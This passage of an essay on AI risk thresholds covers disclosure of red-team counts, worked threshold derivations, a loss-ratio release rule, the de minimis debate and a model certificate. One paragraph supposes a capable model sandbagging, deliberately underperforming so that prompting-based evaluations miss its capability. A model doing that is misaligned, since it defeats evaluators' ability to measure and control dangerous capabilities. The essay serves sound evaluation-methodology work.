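Such figures seem to have been rare. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by developers and found only one measured outcome reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the results of similar prompts were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and at least one of the documents dates from 2023, so the review is weak evidence about the latest reports.

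Kaur's remedy is a form that developers would fill in for each type of harm. It asks for:

- the unit of each trial, such as a prompt or a campaign
- the exact number of trials and of harmful results in that unit
- the number of responses sampled per prompt and the correlation between similar prompts
- the upper confidence bound, with and without a correction for that correlation
- how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to have the capability, and against an acceptable one.

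Kaur argues that this needs little new measurement. That is true of the counts and the simple bound, which a developer could work out in minutes, but the last item is much harder. A developer needs a suitable positive control to measure the first of its two rates, and Kaur concedes that the second is harder still to estimate.

### Why developers avoid numbers

Anthropic's policy used to set more specific requirements. The 2023 version specified how much computing power to spend on elicitation (1%) and required a sixfold buffer, so that a model would have to be scaled up considerably before it could reach a dangerous threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024. It explained that methods had gone out of date as research moved on, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine exactly how large the buffer should be. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, because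 fixed tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required. By 2026 it also considered fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid".

Google DeepMind gives a similar reason, saying that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation, and one limit for every model would make that difficult.

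Critics object that without numbers nobody can tell what would count as failure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard for highly capable models "super vague" and finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest update, welcomes several changes but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

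Anthropic's experience supports arguments both for and against numerical requirements. When it reviewed its first year under the old policy, it found that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. A requirement is of little use if nobody knows how to meet it. But the company could identify and publish this shortfall only because the policy set a figure. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

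Because the science is immature, developers have good reason not to promise that a model's failure rate is below one in a billion, but this doesn't justify leaving out how many campaigns a red team ran, how long each one lasted and how many succeeded. Those are facts about a completed test, so developers don't need a theory of AI risk to report them. Some details could help attackers, but a count of trials rarely would.

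Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and it has begun to build a process for outside reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports. Its policy requires such a review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the published version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's trust can also require a review of any risk report, though that review may stay private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. They assess how strong its reasoning is and say where they disagree, but the policy doesn't set an agreed level of risk for them to judge it against.

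## How should an evaluator set and justify a threshold?

Reviewers can set an agreed level of risk for judging a model in several ways. They can use one cut-off for every case, work out a limit from the stakes, require the developer to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, or compare the model with what is already available. They can also set no limit and just describe the tests the model passed.

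### Five answers

A single cut-off for every behaviour, such as one in a million per campaign, saves effort. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, describes its purpose as avoiding wasteful concern with trivial risks. It also limits companies' discretion. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they have estimated it. Any limit set in advance makes this harder, and a universal one is the hardest to relax, because relaxing it for one model means relaxing it for all of them. The drawback is that one number has to cover behaviours that differ enormously in the harm they could do.

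Koessler and colleagues prefer to start from the harm. A limit might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The same standard, measured in deaths or dollars, can then apply to both cyberattacks and biological attacks. But the estimates are very unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore want these limits to inform decisions but not determine them, mainly by helping companies decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still listed tying acceptance criteria to actual harms as unsolved.

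The "reasonably practicable" approach needs less forecasting. An evaluator can conclude that a developer should switch on a cheap, effective filter without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution and stifling innovation. For certification, a more serious problem is that the principle alone sets no upper limit on risk. A very dangerous model could pass if no affordable safeguard worked, which is why HSE combines the principle with an upper limit.

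Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense because refusing to certify it prevents little harm if anyone can download another model that gives the same answers. European transport regulators use a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. According to Ziosi and colleagues, however, AI developers choose different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

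A baseline that moves with each release can let the total risk grow unnoticed. Suppose the threshold allows a new model to be up to 20% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the newest model is about six times as risky as the original, even though every release passed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing models only with earlier AI can gradually normalise intolerable risks. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI, would avoid this drift.

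Finally, an evaluator could report only that thirty 40-hour campaigns failed. This avoids invented probabilities and gives the developer no target to reach by producing an artificially low estimate, which Koessler and colleagues recognise as a danger of risk thresholds. But whoever releases the model based on that report still accepts some level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' policies, makes this objection to a developer that promised only "acceptable" risk because the science was immature. It calls for a maximum risk in each area, ideally stated as a probability and a severity.

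Rough probabilities are also normal in other fields. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that engineers worried about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements.

The best approach seems to be to set the maximum acceptable risk according to the stakes, require the developer to use cheap safeguards even when the risk is below that maximum, and have the evaluator publish the tests so that others can check the reasoning.

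### A worked threshold

The following derivation uses invented inputs:

1. Society will accept a catastrophe caused with the model's help at most once in 10,000 years.
2. Attackers make 1,000 serious campaigns against the model each year.
3. If a campaign succeeds in getting the dangerous help, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it leads to a catastrophe.

Let q be the probability that a campaign succeeds. The expected number of catastrophes a year is 1,000 × q × 1/1,000, which equals q. This must be no more than 1/10,000, so each campaign can have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

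An evaluator would need about 30,000 independent clean campaigns to show this directly with 95% confidence. At 40 hours each, the campaigns would take 1.2 million hours, or about 600 years of full-time work for one person.

Changing any input by a factor of ten changes the threshold by the same factor:

| Inputs | Threshold per campaign | Clean campaigns needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
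| Catastrophe at most once in 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| Catastrophe at most once in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 campaigns a year | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 100 campaigns a year | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1-in-100 chance that success leads to catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1-in-10,000 chance that success leads to catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
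| All three changed in the stricter direction | 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |
| All three changed in the looser direction | 1 in 10 | 29 |

Two evaluators who disagree by a factor of 100 about each input could therefore reach thresholds a million times apart. This is a good reason to publish the inputs, because readers can't see these disagreements from a figure like "one in 10,000" alone.

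By the same derivation, a developer that checks its customers and so cuts serious campaigns from 1,000 a year to 100 reduces the risk as much as one that makes its model ten times harder to break. Such reductions matter because nobody will run the 30,000 expert campaigns needed to show a low enough success rate by testing alone. Even a very large test, of 299 campaigns with no successes, would show only that the success rate is at most 1%, which is 100 times too high. The remaining factor of 100 would have to come from fewer attackers, or from controls outside the model that make a successful campaign less likely to end in catastrophe, such as restrictions on buying dangerous materials.

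The calculation treats each success as a separate event, but attackers can share a jailbreak. If ten other campaigns copy each new technique before the developer blocks it, every discovery produces eleven successes. The threshold for the probability of discovering a technique then falls to about one in 110,000.

The first input is a moral and political choice. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how cautious to be when these are uncertain. They consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers. A regulator can also see how many models share the allowance. If ten companies each release a model that uses all of it, the expected rate is one catastrophe in 1,000 years.

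### How strong the evidence must be

A threshold defines what counts as an unsafe model. The evaluator still has to decide how confident to be that the model is below it, and the usual 95% confidence level is only a convention. Kaur replaces it with a rule based on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Testing multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio Λ, so they become O × Λ. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

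O × Λ × L ≤ 1

The likelihood ratio therefore has to be no higher than

τ = 1/(L × O)

Suppose a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the evaluator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe (O = 1). Then τ is 0.01, so the tests have to reduce those odds by a factor of at least 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts with no failures if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one fails on 0.5%. If the unsafe rate is one in 10,000 and the acceptable rate is again half that, it takes 92,097.

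Skilled campaigns can be much more efficient. The next table reuses Kaur's illustrative success rates of 90% against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, so each campaign that fails divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine.

| Cost of wrong release relative to delay (L) | Chance the model is unsafe, before testing | Evidence must divide the odds by | Clean campaigns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
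| 100 | 50% | 100 | 3 |
| 100 | 10% | 11 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 5 |
| 1 million | 10% | 111,000 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | None |

These campaigns distinguish models that usually break from models that rarely do. They would be almost useless for distinguishing a success rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, so six of them can't replace the 30,000 in the previous example.

In the last row, the developer is so confident at the start that the rule lets it release the model without any tests. A developer that chooses its own value of O can therefore skip testing. An outside body should set O, or the developer should have to justify its choice with evidence from similar models.

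The rule also shows that the 95% convention implies a judgement about how much worse a wrong release is than a needless delay. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is close to zero. A test just large enough to rule out the unsafe rate at 95% confidence gives a likelihood ratio of 0.05. Starting from even odds, that justifies release only if a wrong release is at most 20 times as bad as a needless delay. Few people would say that about a release that helped someone start an epidemic.

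If the model may be sandbagging, prompting alone may never provide the evidence the rule requires. With L at 100 and even starting odds that the model has the capability, the evaluator must reduce the odds a hundredfold. But if a capable model has a 50% chance of sandbagging, clean results from prompting can at best halve them. The rest of the evidence has to come from other methods, such as fine-tuning.

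### Should anyone ignore a small risk?

Philosophers disagree about whether there should be any cut-off below which people may ignore a risk. Martin Peterson, who greatly influenced the modern debate, examined three ways of defining a de minimis risk in 2002 and rejected all of them. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) sets out his analysis.

Under one definition, a risk is de minimis if its probability is no higher than that of similar natural risks. But some natural risks are serious, such as the risk from radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses. And some risks have no natural equivalent.

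Another definition treats a risk as negligible if nobody can detect its effects. Peterson objected with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which different substances each add 0.5 percentage points to a person's chance of death. One raises it from about zero to 0.5%, so doctors can identify the victims. Another raises it from 10% to 10.5%, and the extra deaths can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. The added risk is the same in both cases. By the same reasoning, a harmful answer from a model matters just as much if investigators could never trace the harm to it.

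The third definition uses a specific number. Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one 0.001% higher. He concluded that the limit exists but is vague. A risk of one in a trillion is clearly negligible even if one in a million is debatable.

Lundgren and Stefánsson think this still cannot work, because the limit depends on how many people face the risk. In an imaginary world of 10²⁰ people, if each person had a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, about 100 million would die.

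Lundgren and Stefánsson's main argument is a dilemma about where to apply the limit. Suppose a regulator may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death when it affects no more than 1,000 people, and a new chemical exposes 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each to that risk. The regulator may ignore the risk in each town, where the expected number of deaths is 0.001, but the expected number across the country is ten. To avoid this, the regulator must consider the whole population over time, along with other chemicals that may arrive later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody can do this in practice, so the principle either allows regulators to ignore near-certain deaths or is unusable.

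This is a strong argument against a fixed cut-off per response, since a company can call the risk from each response negligible while its model causes harm every week. The argument is weaker against a limit derived from total exposure, such as the worked threshold above, which counts all the campaigns in a year. That threshold uses rough inputs and leaves out future models, but an evaluator can use it now and correct it later.

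One objection to ignoring a small risk completely is that it can make a worse option seem as good as a better one. Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. The other paint is plainly better, but someone who ignored that risk would have to call them equally good. The same applies to two versions of a model that are identical except that one has a free filter that slightly reduces the risk and blocks no legitimate requests.

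Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it, and they argue only against ignoring it. Someone who takes a medicine despite its known side effects has considered the risk and accepted it. An evaluator who measures a risk, compares it with a limit and records what remains is also accepting it. The argument therefore does not rule out certification thresholds, but it does count against treating a pass as a reason to stop thinking about the risk.

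### Replies to the critics

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, reply from the perspective of risk science. They note that the debate has relied mostly on probabilities, and they also consider approaches based on uncertainty. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, quote Aven and Seif's view that the principle is "meaningful and useful" in practice. The quality of the evidence matters to a certifier, since a one-in-a-million estimate based on a well-tested physical process deserves more trust than the same figure based on a guess. But Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued that setting a cut-off for any level of uncertainty brings the dilemma back at that level.

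*Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) gives the most developed defence of ignoring tiny probabilities. In one example, a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, but the war would kill billions of people, so the expected number of deaths from refusing is more than one. If every possibility counts in proportion to its probability, you should hand over the wallet. Smith thinks you may keep it, and a rule that lets people ignore tiny probabilities explains why.

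A similar threat could block any AI model, since somebody can always describe an outcome terrible enough to outweigh its benefits. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that higher stakes should lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. It replies to this objection that it is hardly relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim are "very far from tiny". That may be a good reply for AI as a whole, but it does not settle how to treat a one-in-a-billion failure in one model.

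Smith also finds problems with probability cut-offs. Suppose officials hold a lottery in which they draw one ticket from a huge barrel and kill an innocent person if it is marked. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill someone than a drive to a pharmacy. Most people ignore the risk of the drive, but ignoring the risk of the lottery would be outrageous.

He attributes the difference to how abnormal each death would be. A fatal accident on a short, familiar drive would need a special explanation, such as brake failure, while drawing the marked ticket would need no more explanation than drawing any other. On this view, people may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, whatever their probability.

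Sampling from a language model seems more like the lottery. The software draws tokens at random, so if a model has a small chance of giving a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt, that answer can appear without anything going wrong. On Smith's view, a certifier would therefore have little reason to ignore that chance. A harmful answer that appeared only if several independent safeguards failed at once would more plausibly count as abnormal.

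Lundgren and Stefánsson reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) that abnormality is a poor guide to danger. They note that extremely high levels of radon are both more abnormal and more harmful than ordinary levels. They also repeat the playground objection, since the children's condition could be abnormal as well as rare.

Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone who knows only the average radon level has no reason to call a high level abnormal, but a high level would need explaining if the building materials had already passed a thorough test for radioactivity. For the playground, he suggests using ordinary expected value as a tie-breaker, which favours the safer paint. He accepts that people may sometimes ignore even extreme outcomes. For example,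 someone choosing between two grocery shops need not consider the chance of hitting a diplomat's car on the way and indirectly starting a nuclear war.

The tie-breaker is a good fix, and it would also favour the version of the model with the free filter. The grocery example helps a certifier less, because nobody is trying to cause that crash. A red team tests what happens when people deliberately try to cause unusual events, and their success would need little explanation.

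### Splitting one risk into many

With any probability cut-off, people can divide a risk until each part is small enough to pass. Smith gives the example of a house with a one-in-10,000 chance of having asbestos in its walls, split evenly between blue and brown asbestos. If the cut-off is one in 15,000, the homeowner has to consider the risk of asbestos. But the risk from each colour is one in 20,000, so someone who lists the colours separately can ignore both and drill into the walls.

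A developer could get a failing model certified by splitting a forbidden behaviour into narrower ones. Suppose the threshold is one in a million per campaign, and the chance that a campaign gets help with any dangerous pathogen is 20 in a million. The model fails by a factor of 20. If the developer instead certifies 25 pathogens separately, and each accounts for an equal share of that chance, the chance for each is 0.8 in a million, so the same model passes all 25 certifications.

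This can also happen without bad intent. Mumpower warned that large gaps can develop between the nominal cut-off and the actual level of risk. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a text from the US National Academies, says the definition of a de minimis risk should allow for multiple sources of risk.

An evaluator should set one limit for a whole category of behaviours rather than a separate limit for each. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket-launch rules used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but it no longer depended on how many dangers the rules listed. For AI, the evaluator should fix the list of behaviours before testing and compare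 the sum of their probabilities with the limit.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Estimates of very low probabilities usually depend on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the probability was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind such a figure is far larger than the figure.

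Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report normally estimates only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. For example, a report might estimate this probability at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

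A 1% chance of a flaw in the argument seems more realistic for AI. With the same one-in-a-thousand risk if the argument is wrong, the second term alone is one in 100,000. The overall risk can't be lower than that, however low the main estimate is.

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence about how common mistakes are. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and retraction catches only the worst flaws. In hospitals, where an error can kill someone, roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong. A sample of papers from two leading journals found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying. None of these rates applies directly to AI safety reports, but they make a one-in-a-billion chance of error hard to believe.

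Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, uncertainty is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than the estimate, because almost any other value would be.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests looking for errors separately in the theory, the model and the calculations. For an AI certificate, the theory might be that a listed behaviour is the main route to harm, and the model might be the assumption that the red team resembles real attackers. The calculations include the grading and the statistics. Doubt about each of the three adds to the total doubt about the certificate, just as doubt about each claim adds to the total doubt about a safety case.

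In the worked example, the threshold was one in 10,000 per campaign, so a floor of one in 100,000 uses up a tenth of it. But in the earlier example of a safety case whose tests might be irrelevant to real use, the floor was about one in 1,000, which is ten times this threshold.

A second argument can lower the floor if it does not depend on the first. Suppose red-team results and a study of the training data both indicate that a model lacks some knowledge, and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the risk is one in a thousand when all the evidence is flawed, adding the second argument lowers the floor from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. But if there is a 0.5% chance that a single mistake undermines both, such as an incomplete list of dangerous topics, the floor falls only to about one in 200,000. Evaluators should look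 for a different kind of evidence before gathering more of the kind they already have.

### What a certificate should state

A certificate should give readers enough information to disagree with it. The example below uses invented figures for a model available only through the developer's servers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Producing a complete, working exploit for any software flaw on an agreed list |
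| Attacker | A professional security tester with eight hours, ordinary paid access and no ability to fine-tune the model |
| Unit | One campaign |
| Exposure | At most 50 such campaigns in six months |
| Threshold | 2% per campaign, which allows one expected success in that period |
| Upper bound | 2%, from 149 independent campaigns with no successes |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Untested assumptions | Real attackers are no more skilled than the testers, and nobody shares a working jailbreak |
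| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its safeguards, exposure passes 50 campaigns, or someone publishes a jailbreak |

The evaluator needs to describe the assumed attacker with particular care. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticizes companies' thresholds for often leaving it unclear whether they assume a novice or an expert.

The evaluator should give the reasons for the threshold, including the harm it allows for and, if the evaluator used the loss-ratio rule to decide how much evidence was enough, the values of L and O. Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the failure rates they aim to detect and the decision criteria before they decide on release. Otherwise a developer could see the results and then choose a threshold that the model meets.

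An expiry date matters because companies retest on different schedules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that their safety frameworks differ in how often they require evaluations and how much margin they leave between test results and thresholds.

The 149 clean campaigns in the example might be enough for exploits that software companies can quickly patch. They would be far too few for a pathogen protocol with a threshold of one in 10,000, because they leave an upper bound of about 2%, which is 200 times the threshold. In such cases, Kaur wants developers to admit in their reports that the testing falls short and name the other evidence they rely on.
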